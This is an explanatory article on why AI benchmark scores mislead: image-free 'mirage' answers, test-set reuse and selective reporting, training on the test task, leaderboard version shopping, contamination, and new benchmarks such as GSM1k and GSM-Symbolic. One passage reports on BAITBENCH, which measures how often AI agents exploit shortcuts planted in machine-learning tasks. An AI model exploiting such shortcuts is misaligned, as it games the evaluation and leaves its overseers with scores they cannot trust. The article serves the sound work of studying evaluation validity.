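The mirage score exaggerates the problem because it does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 75% with the scans would have a mirage score of 67% even if it guessed at random without them. Comparing the raw accuracies with chance is more informative, and the table does this for three of the benchmarks. The accuracies without images come from the team's counts of correct answers.

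| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1, no images | GPT-5.1, images | Gemini 3 Pro, no images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 44.6% | 81.0% |

Both models did far better than chance without the images, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. But the images helped a great deal. By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without the images and gained 36.7 points from them, which contradicts their statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from them.

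GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. The team suggests that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that assumes there is a picture also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. Developers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that need no image, and this result means they will miss some.

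The team's most extreme result is on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a small, text-only language model, the three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it ranked first, ahead of all the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because Alibaba released the model about nine months before the benchmark appeared.

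Some answers given without images reflect real knowledge. A doctor who reads that a patient has a fever and a cough will rightly think of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray. If a model does the same, its answer is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the model can read an X-ray. Medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the ReXVQA result, though, since the radiologists had both that knowledge and the X-rays. The small model had more likely learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers wrote questions and answers, and those patterns are useless in a hospital.

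This is close to what OpenAI meant by cheating, since the model succeeded by training on the benchmark's own questions. Their wording reveals enough for a model to reach first place, so a high score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that any model understands X-rays. The result does not show that the leading models succeeded in the same way.

### Keeping only the questions that need the picture

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. They first test all the models being compared without showing them the images, remove every question that at least one model answers correctly, and then test the models normally on the rest. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

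Many of the removed questions may be good. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half the questions from a flawless benchmark.

The cleaning also leaves unusually hard questions. All three models got them wrong without the image, so any model that gives some weight to the wording will lean towards a wrong answer. On what was left of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, worse than guessing. The team therefore warns against treating the new scores as absolute measures, or comparing them with those of models that were not used in the cleaning.

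Comparisons among the three models are more useful. On the full MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 was 8 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the cleaned version it was 1.1 points behind. With only 428 questions left, a 1.1-point difference could easily be chance, but the loss of an 8-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. The two models also switched ranks on MedXpertQA-MM, by margins small enough to be chance.

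### Why training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way developers train these models. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The usual training loss measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

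H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the uncertainty about the answer given the variables after the bar, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question's wording nearly determines the answer, I is close to zero, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. Adding more questions of the same kind does not change this, just as adding more photographs of camels on sand does not teach a model to ignore the sand.

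Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on questions from ten fields, including X-rays, documents and video. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image, though this figure includes lucky guesses. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the field.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this behaviour in the internal activity of two open models when an image is present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the image. They trained simple classifiers to recognise such answers from that activity, using pairs of rewordings of the same question about the same image. On VQA-RAD, these classifiers were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 62% and 59% for classifiers that used only the words of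 the answers.

The researchers hypothesise that a model answers from the text when the question is rich in clues, and otherwise forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. In one of the models, the wording of MMMU-Pro questions made the correct answer more probable than a bare "What is the answer?" did, while the wording of VQA-RAD questions made it less probable. Mirage-like answers were common on both benchmarks. If the distinction is right, rewriting questions to remove clues would stop only the answers that rely on the text. The evidence is correlational.

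Training can at least teach models to detect that an image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. They then showed the models each training question with its real image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and taught them to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But some models also declined to answer questions about valid images. In four runs of one model, this happened 3.5% to 25% of the time.

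A model that declines to answer when the X-ray is missing may still ignore what an X-ray shows when one is provided. It only has to check that the image is the right type, then answer from the wording of the question. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray.

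## Tuning models and prompts to the test

A benchmark can influence a model that never trains on any of its questions. Developers may use the benchmark scores to choose the network's design, when to stop training, the wording of the prompts and the mix of training data, and they then choose which benchmarks to report. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, describes three routes by which information about a test can reach a model. Two are through the data, and the third is through the evaluator, when developers repeatedly query the same held-out set.

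OpenAI's argument for zero-shot testing addresses only the training data. CLIP can classify ImageNet images without training on labelled examples from ImageNet, but a team that keeps checking CLIP's ImageNet score is still using the labels.

### How much luck the winner carries

Suppose a developer has k equally good models, each of which would answer a share p of unlimited new questions correctly. The developer tests them all on the same n questions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score differs from p by chance, with a standard error of

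σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If these chance errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the winner's expected score is

p + m_k · σ

Here m_k is the average maximum of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 models, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. On new questions, the winner's expected score falls back to p, because it was never better than the other models.

The number of questions matters much more than the number of models. If 100 models are each right half the time, the best will score about 0.6 points too high on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and about 5.6 points too high on a test of 500 questions. On the 30 questions in one year's two papers of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, it will score about 23 points too high.

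Developers can overfit more than this by combining what they learn from each query. For example, a developer might submit 1,000 sets of coin-toss answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and see only the scores. The best set will get about 51.6% right. But if the developer reverses every set that scores below half and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote will get about 60%. Each set now agrees with the hidden answers very slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these advantages. On new questions the same procedure would get 50%, so the entire gain is adaptive overfitting.

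### What the CLIP team tuned

Radford and colleagues list their repeated checks on full validation sets among CLIP's limitations, and add that such sets often contain thousands of labelled examples.

The team even chose CLIP's training method by comparing how quickly models learned to classify ImageNet pictures zero-shot. A language model that predicted the exact caption learned three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching from predicting those words to matching pictures with texts made learning another four times faster. These differences are too large to be luck, but the choice still depended on ImageNet results.

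OpenAI also worked on the prompts. Putting the category name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name. Averaging the text encoder's output over 80 different wordings, such as "A photo of a big {label}", added another 3.5 points. Together the two steps added almost 5 points. The average gain across 36 datasets was about the same, roughly what the team would have got from four times as much computing power. Without these steps, CLIP would have scored about 71% on ImageNet instead of 76.2%, and OpenAI could not have said that CLIP matched the original ResNet-50.

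Very little of that gain can be luck, given 50,000 validation images. A gain is also to be expected, because CLIP's training texts are mostly sentences and a bare word is an unusual input. A bare word can also be ambiguous, as with ImageNet's two categories called "crane", a bird and a machine. The improved prompts would very probably help on new photographs of the same kind.

It is less clear that "zero-shot" is the right name for the result. Someone with a new collection of unlabelled pictures can copy the phrase "a photo of a", but can't check which other wordings help. ImageNet's validation set has 50 labelled pictures per category, and a classifier trained on CLIP's features needed only 16 per category to match zero-shot CLIP. CLIP's developers therefore had more labelled pictures to consult than the classifier needed for training, although the comparison is limited because choosing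 a prompt extracts far less information from the labels than training does.

Ethan Perez and colleagues raised the same objection about language models in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). Researchers were reporting that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, while using many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the handful, the prompts were on average barely better than random ones, and much worse than prompts chosen with a large labelled set. A score obtained with a tuned prompt is therefore accurate for people who have enough labelled examples to tune one, but too high for people with only a few, whom the phrase "few-shot" seems to describe.

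### Choosing the datasets

Radford and colleagues admit that they assembled the 27 datasets behind their main results somewhat haphazardly, and that the collection is "undeniably co-adapted" with CLIP. The choice of datasets could account for some of CLIP's lead over earlier models. To limit the risk of favouring their own model, they first compared CLIP with earlier models on 12 datasets that another group had assembled in 2019. With a linear classifier trained on each model's features, the best CLIP model beat the best earlier one by an average of 2.6 points on those 12 datasets and by 5 points on the 27.

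The larger collection adds 15 datasets to those 12. CLIP's lead rises from 2.6 points to 5, so it must average about 7 points on the added datasets. CLIP's biggest gains over the best ImageNet model came on tasks such as reading text in pictures, working out where a photograph was taken and recognising actions in videos. OpenAI itself built one of the added datasets, Country211.

The team had a reasonable defence. The older collection has no tests of reading, geography or actions, and most of its tasks resemble ImageNet's, so it may favour models trained on ImageNet. Some other models trained without labels also did noticeably better on the larger collection, which would be odd if the team had assembled it only to flatter CLIP. The larger collection also includes several tasks that zero-shot CLIP does badly, such as detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects. The 5-point and 2.6-point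 figures measure different things, so the first is not simply an inflated version of the second. Neither collection is a random sample of the tasks people might want a vision model to do.

Testing on new images for each of the 27 datasets would not settle this, because the possible bias lies in which tasks the team included. The lead would probably be about 5 points again.

### Why reuse often does little harm

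In practice, heavy reuse of a test set has done less damage than the coin-tossing example suggests. The ranking of models hardly changed on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, for example. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Entrants can check their scores on one held-out set throughout the competition, but a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Scores on the two sets mostly agreed, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

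One explanation is that real models are much more alike than coin tosses. Horia Mania and colleagues showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. A small change to the earlier calculation shows why. If the chance errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected excess becomes

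m_k · σ · √(1 − ρ)

Luck that all the models share raises every score equally, including the published one, so it does not affect the ranking. With a correlation of 0.75 between the models, choosing the highest score inflates it half as much as it would if the models were independent.

This is reassuring about ImageNet, which is large and which developers have mostly used to compare similar models, but it is much less informative about selective reporting. Kaggle's organisers can measure overfitting because they hold back a second set of answers and score the entries on it. When a company tries 30 versions of a model and publishes only the best result, readers don't know about the other 29, and there is usually no unused test set to check that result against. The Kaggle study also compared scores on two samples from the same source, so it could not have detected a bias in the choice of tasks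 or prompts.

### Practising the task

Developers of language models can also tailor their training data to a test without using any of its questions. Some add questions and answers to the general text, or rewrite part of that text to resemble a quiz. The teams behind Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by comparing benchmark scores across different mixes. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call these practices "training on the test task". They do not regard it as misconduct, but they argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

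They tested 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that take several steps. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because developers began to mention such practices in their reports around then. Then they fitted the accuracy A with

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

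C is the computing power used for training, c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved greatly, while the newer ones improved little. Afterwards the difference between the older and newer models was small and not statistically significant.

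Older models may have caught up for some other reason, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned some of them on data for the test task. The fine-tuned models then outperformed the others by about as much as newer models had, and the gap disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned the rest as well.

A second experiment makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for most of the lead. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks with four possible answers per question, usually do not show the model a list of options. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Newer models had no clear lead in this form, but they had a large one when the same questions came with a list of options, as in MMLU. On MMLU itself, they lost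 their lead when the list was removed. Models that had memorised the answers should have done well in either form, so the newer models seem mainly to have been better at multiple choice.

The practice also changed the ranking. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. By the researchers' measure, progress since November 2023 in what models could achieve with a given amount of computing power was one-sixth as large after the adjustment.

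The newer models really did solve more of the arithmetic problems, and someone who uses a model without training it further benefits from its earlier training on similar problems. The adjustment also does more than teach the test's format, since 600,000 mathematics problems teach some mathematics. But the experiment undermines the inference from a higher score to a better general training method, because a small amount of extra training could later make up much of the lead. The models are all from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the leading systems of 2026.

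### The same preparation for everyone

If practice distorts comparisons, one remedy is to prepare every model equally before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions. They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. To measure agreement they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models:

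τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without preparation, τ averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average. With preparation, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics tests agreed only moderately without preparation, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 with preparation.

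Fine-tuning might create this agreement by making the models alike. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For models without instruction training, the ranking on this text before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order seems to reflect differences between the models that existed before fine-tuning. For instruction-trained models, the average τ was only 0.51.

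The choice of benchmarks probably favours the method somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues left out six candidates that showed anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Those may be the cases in which preparation does not work. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot easily fine-tune some commercial models. The team recommends the method for comparing what models could achieve after adaptation, and ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use.

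The effect of preparation also depends on the training material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points. They propose a method that needs only one labelled example. It first trains the model on that example by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. It then trains the model on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often across repeated attempts.

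To see whether this inflates scores, the researchers let models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The models did almost as well on the second half as on the first.

They then applied the method to a family of mathematics models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. In scores published by different teams, seven-billion-parameter versions trained further for reasoning led the original by 27 points on average, though this may partly reflect differences in how the teams ran the tests. After every model had practised, the lead almost vanished. Versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still kept a consistent lead, so the method can detect an improvement that practice does not explain.

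Researchers can also look for inflated scores without training anything. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared models' scores on the 2025 AIME with their scores on the older MATH-500. Only models released after the contest, in February 2025, could have trained on its problems. If m is a model's accuracy on MATH-500 and y its accuracy on the AIME, they fitted

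logit(y) = α + β · logit(m) + γ · P

where P is 1 for models released after the contest and 0 for earlier ones. This is the same kind of line that researchers use for ImageNet and its shifted test sets, and γ is how far the later models lie above it. Across 90 models γ was positive, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude that there is no clear sign of inflation, though they cannot rule out a modest amount. The test can miss inflation that affects both benchmarks, since every model in the comparison is newer than MATH-500. A positive γ would also be ambiguous, because companies may simply have become better at training models for hard contest problems.

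### Publishing only the best version

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type in whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model i a strength βᵢ so that

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Selection can distort even this kind of test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the ones they chose. Meta tested 27 versions privately in a single month before it released Llama 4.

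For 27 equally good versions, m_k is about 2, so the best score would be about two standard errors too high. If each version received 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, its win rate would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and the top-scoring version would appear to win nearly 52% of its contests instead of 50%. This small advantage can raise a model several places where the leading models are close together.

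LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputed the study, saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases and that the researchers' simulation wrongly treated the versions as equally good. If one version is better, choosing it is ordinary development.

The reply is right about that, but it answers only part of the criticism. If the site counted only votes cast after the company had chosen a version, luck would no longer inflate the published score. But the company could still use private testing to learn what this group of voters likes and adjust its model to suit them. Developers who can test only one version have far less opportunity to do so.

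Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights received less than 30% between them. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because the site seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models to visitors too rarely. That is a reason to read their criticism with some care, though their main proposal, that the site should publish every result and let nobody withdraw one, would bind Cohere too. A more basic limit is that the ArenaHard result, like fitting CLIP to ImageNet, shows only that training on data from a test's source raises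 the score on that kind of test. Some of the improvement may well be useful elsewhere, because visitors' questions are closer to everyday use than multiple-choice quizzes are, but the rise in ArenaHard wins doesn't measure how much.

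## Cleaner tests of generalisation

Some of the best-known public tests have leaked so widely that a high score on them means little by itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports the share of each test set that leaks from four recent base models, which have not yet had post-training. The share ranged from 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 80.1% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, and from 6.7% to 96.3% on HumanEval. None of the four models leaked anything from MATH-500. Because leakage varies so much between models and tests, subtracting a standard amount would not correct old scores.

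The alternative is to use questions that the model is unlikely to have seen. Researchers have written new questions, altered old ones, waited for new contests, kept questions secret and used problems with no published answer. All of these methods help against copied questions, but some deal better than others with the other factors that can raise a score.

### New questions in an old style

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the company Scale AI built a new test to match GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems. A typical GSM8K problem is to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The GSM1k problems are of the same kind and need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

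Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and then, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. A second person solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a quality audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, and large numbers are harder for models, so the team dropped another 170 to match the answer sizes.

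The team took this care because a new test that is slightly too hard makes every model's score on the original look inflated, as happened with ImageNetV2. They ran three further checks. In the first, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in sets of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. So the new problems do not seem harder for people.

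The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have been trained on GSM8K. Each scored about the same on both tests. This is weak evidence that the tests are equally hard, because a model that fails almost every problem can hardly do worse on a harder test. The largest GPT-2 solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones.

The table shows some of the results. The last column comes from a second prompt, whose worked examples were not from GSM8K.

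| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
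| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

With the first prompt, 17 of the 63 models' scores fell by more than chance would normally produce, and two rose by more. Chance alone would put one or two models in each group, so some of the drops are real. Results for individual models are less reliable. DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 3.1 points higher on the new test with the first prompt and 6.4 points lower with the second. Its GSM8K score also rose from 19% to 76% between the two prompts, probably because the automatic marking counts correct answers in the wrong format as errors.

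Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on families of models. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Perhaps their developers filtered the training data better, or a model that can do the arithmetic can do well without leaked answers. The team favours the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

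To see whether leaked questions caused the drops, the team measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test questions:

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c allows comparison between models that split text differently. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). But Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and assigned them fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them high probability and hardly dropped at all, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. So leaks are probably only part of the cause. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

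A twin test can also miss inflation, because its new questions are of the same kind as the original ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on duplicates of half the MuSR puzzles, its score rose just as much on the other half. A model trained on thousands of GSM8K-style problems will likewise do well on GSM1k, with no gap between the two scores. GPT-4o's result shows that its GSM8K score was a fair estimate for new problems of that kind, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on other mathematics.

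### Old questions with changed details

Altering existing questions takes much less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model must work out the cost of a 60-minute call, which is $31. A model that has only memorised "31" will fail when the prices change.

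The Apple team tested 25 models. On the original questions, 21 of them scored near or above the top of their range on the 50 altered sets. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% on the original questions to 79.1% on the altered ones, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95% to 94.9%, and OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

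There are two objections, one about chance and one about difficulty. The 5,000 altered questions came from only 100 originals, and a model that would get 85% of all such problems right could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92% on a particular 100. The team treated the original score as exact and found that the 50 new scores differed from it for most models. They acknowledge that the drops are no longer statistically significant if they also allow for chance in the original score.

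Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the models again and fitted

logit P(correct) = a + b · V + c · γ + uₜ

V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, so b measures the effect of the alteration. uₜ lets each template t have its own difficulty. γ measures the size of the numbers in the question as the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so changing 20 to 200 raises γ by 1.

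Without γ in the formula, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. The altered questions also contained larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. After adjusting for this, four of the eight drops were no longer significant.

Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the scores had dropped. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic rather than reasoning. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples began with a list of the quantities in the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation the team found was that the models were reproducing patterns from training.

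A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and 100 templates are too few to detect a small one. Most of the models scored lower, but this is limited evidence of a real drop because they all answered the same questions, and an awkward set of new numbers would have hurt them all. The 20 models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier. The safest conclusion is that a few small models depended on familiar questions, as GSM1k also suggested for the Phi, Gemma and Mistral families. GSM-Symbolic does not show that language models in general cannot reason, and GPT-4o's result in the original paper already counted against that claim.

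Changing the numbers can also make a problem harder in less obvious ways. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers change the mathematical constraints. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) deliberately makes some competition problems harder, so that the old method no longer works. A model may score lower on those problems because it still uses a memorised method or because it lacks the harder skill.

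A model's wrong answers can show whether it is recalling a memorised solution or just finding the question hard. In the Monty Hall puzzle, the contestant should switch doors. If the doors are made of glass and the contestant is already pointing at the car, a model that still recommends switching has recalled the answer to the original puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that look much the same but have different answers. The best models were close to perfect on the originals and did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the stock solution. Difficulty alone would not make them settle on that answer. But these puzzles are famous, so models have probably seen them far more often than a typical test question.

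Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to their problems. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems of this kind, accuracy fell to 63.1% for GPT-4o and 77.4% for o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest model in the study.

Memorised answers don't explain this well, because showing two of the models eight solved versions of the same problem did not restore their accuracy. The models seem more likely to be relying on a shortcut, which is to use every number in the problem. This usually works in school arithmetic, where nearly every number matters. Some of the added details are arguably relevant, though. One question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful reader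 might well leave out the donated ones.

Weakness to distracting context seems to have become less common. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Of the models it tests, only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained distracting context.

A model can still answer altered questions with a memorised method. That is a fair way to pass an arithmetic test, but it is weak evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems. *MatheMagic* (2025) goes further by inventing rules of arithmetic. The model has to work out the rule from examples and apply it even where it contradicts ordinary mathematics.

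### Questions newer than the model

A question written after developers collected a model's training data cannot have leaked into that data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) therefore collects programming problems published since May 2023 and records their publication dates. DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter programming model in September 2023, and its accuracy fell sharply on problems published after August. GPT-4o's accuracy fell on problems published after its official training-data cutoff in November.

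Harder problems probably don't explain the drops, because they should have lowered other models' scores too, and those did not change drastically from month to month. Unlike GPT-2 on GSM1k, these other models were good enough at the task for a change in difficulty to affect their scores. The drops also occurred mainly on problems from LeetCode, while performance on problems from the other websites was fairly steady. That pattern fits a leak from LeetCode better than a general weakness on new problems.

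Annual mathematics contests work the same way. Zhang and colleagues (not the GSM1k team) found no clear sign of inflated scores in their AIME comparison, but a contest with only 30 questions a year can detect only large effects.

Dates are an imperfect guide to whether a model has already seen a test problem. A company may state a cutoff for the main training text and then use newer material in post-training. An agent with web access can look up a solution posted yesterday. A new contest problem may also be an old problem in different words, in which case its date doesn't show whether the model has seen the idea.

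The advantage also fades, since this year's contest becomes part of next year's training data. One response is to keep adding questions. *PHYRD* (2026) starts with 106 theoretical physics problems and promises dated additions from newly published research. But scores from different months then come from different questions, so comparing them requires showing that the questions are equally hard.

### Keeping the questions secret

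A test stays useful for longer if its questions are kept secret. Zhang and colleagues published only 50 examples from GSM1k with their results. They promised to release the rest in June 2025, or earlier if three open models built on different base models reached 95%. Scale AI paid its workers about $180,000 to write, solve and check the problems, or roughly $150 for each one in the final set, and a single leak could have wasted most of that money.

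To test models that run only on a company's own computers, the team had to send the company the secret questions. They believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but they could not check, so they kept a few finished problems in reserve. If a later model did much better on the questions the companies had received than on the reserved ones, that would suggest a leak.

The harder problem is that outsiders must trust the owner of a secret test that the questions are clear, the answers are right, and the new test is as hard as the old one. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, even though anyone could inspect them. Similar faults in a secret test could go unnoticed for years. The owner also decides which models to test, so a small developer or an outside critic may have no way to get a score. Promising to publish the test later, as with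 GSM1k, is a sensible compromise because it protects the questions while they matter most and eventually lets others check the results.

Keeping a test set secret doesn't prevent tuning either, so its owner also has to limit the number of attempts or, as Kaggle does, score the final model on a second set that nobody has used.

### Problems with no published answer

Using research problems is another way to avoid copied answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for problems from current research whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. They received 50, on topics from fluid flow to black holes. A leading specialist could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while an expert from a neighbouring field would need much longer.

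The team tested five AI agents, each once with web search and once without. All of them could write and run programs.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

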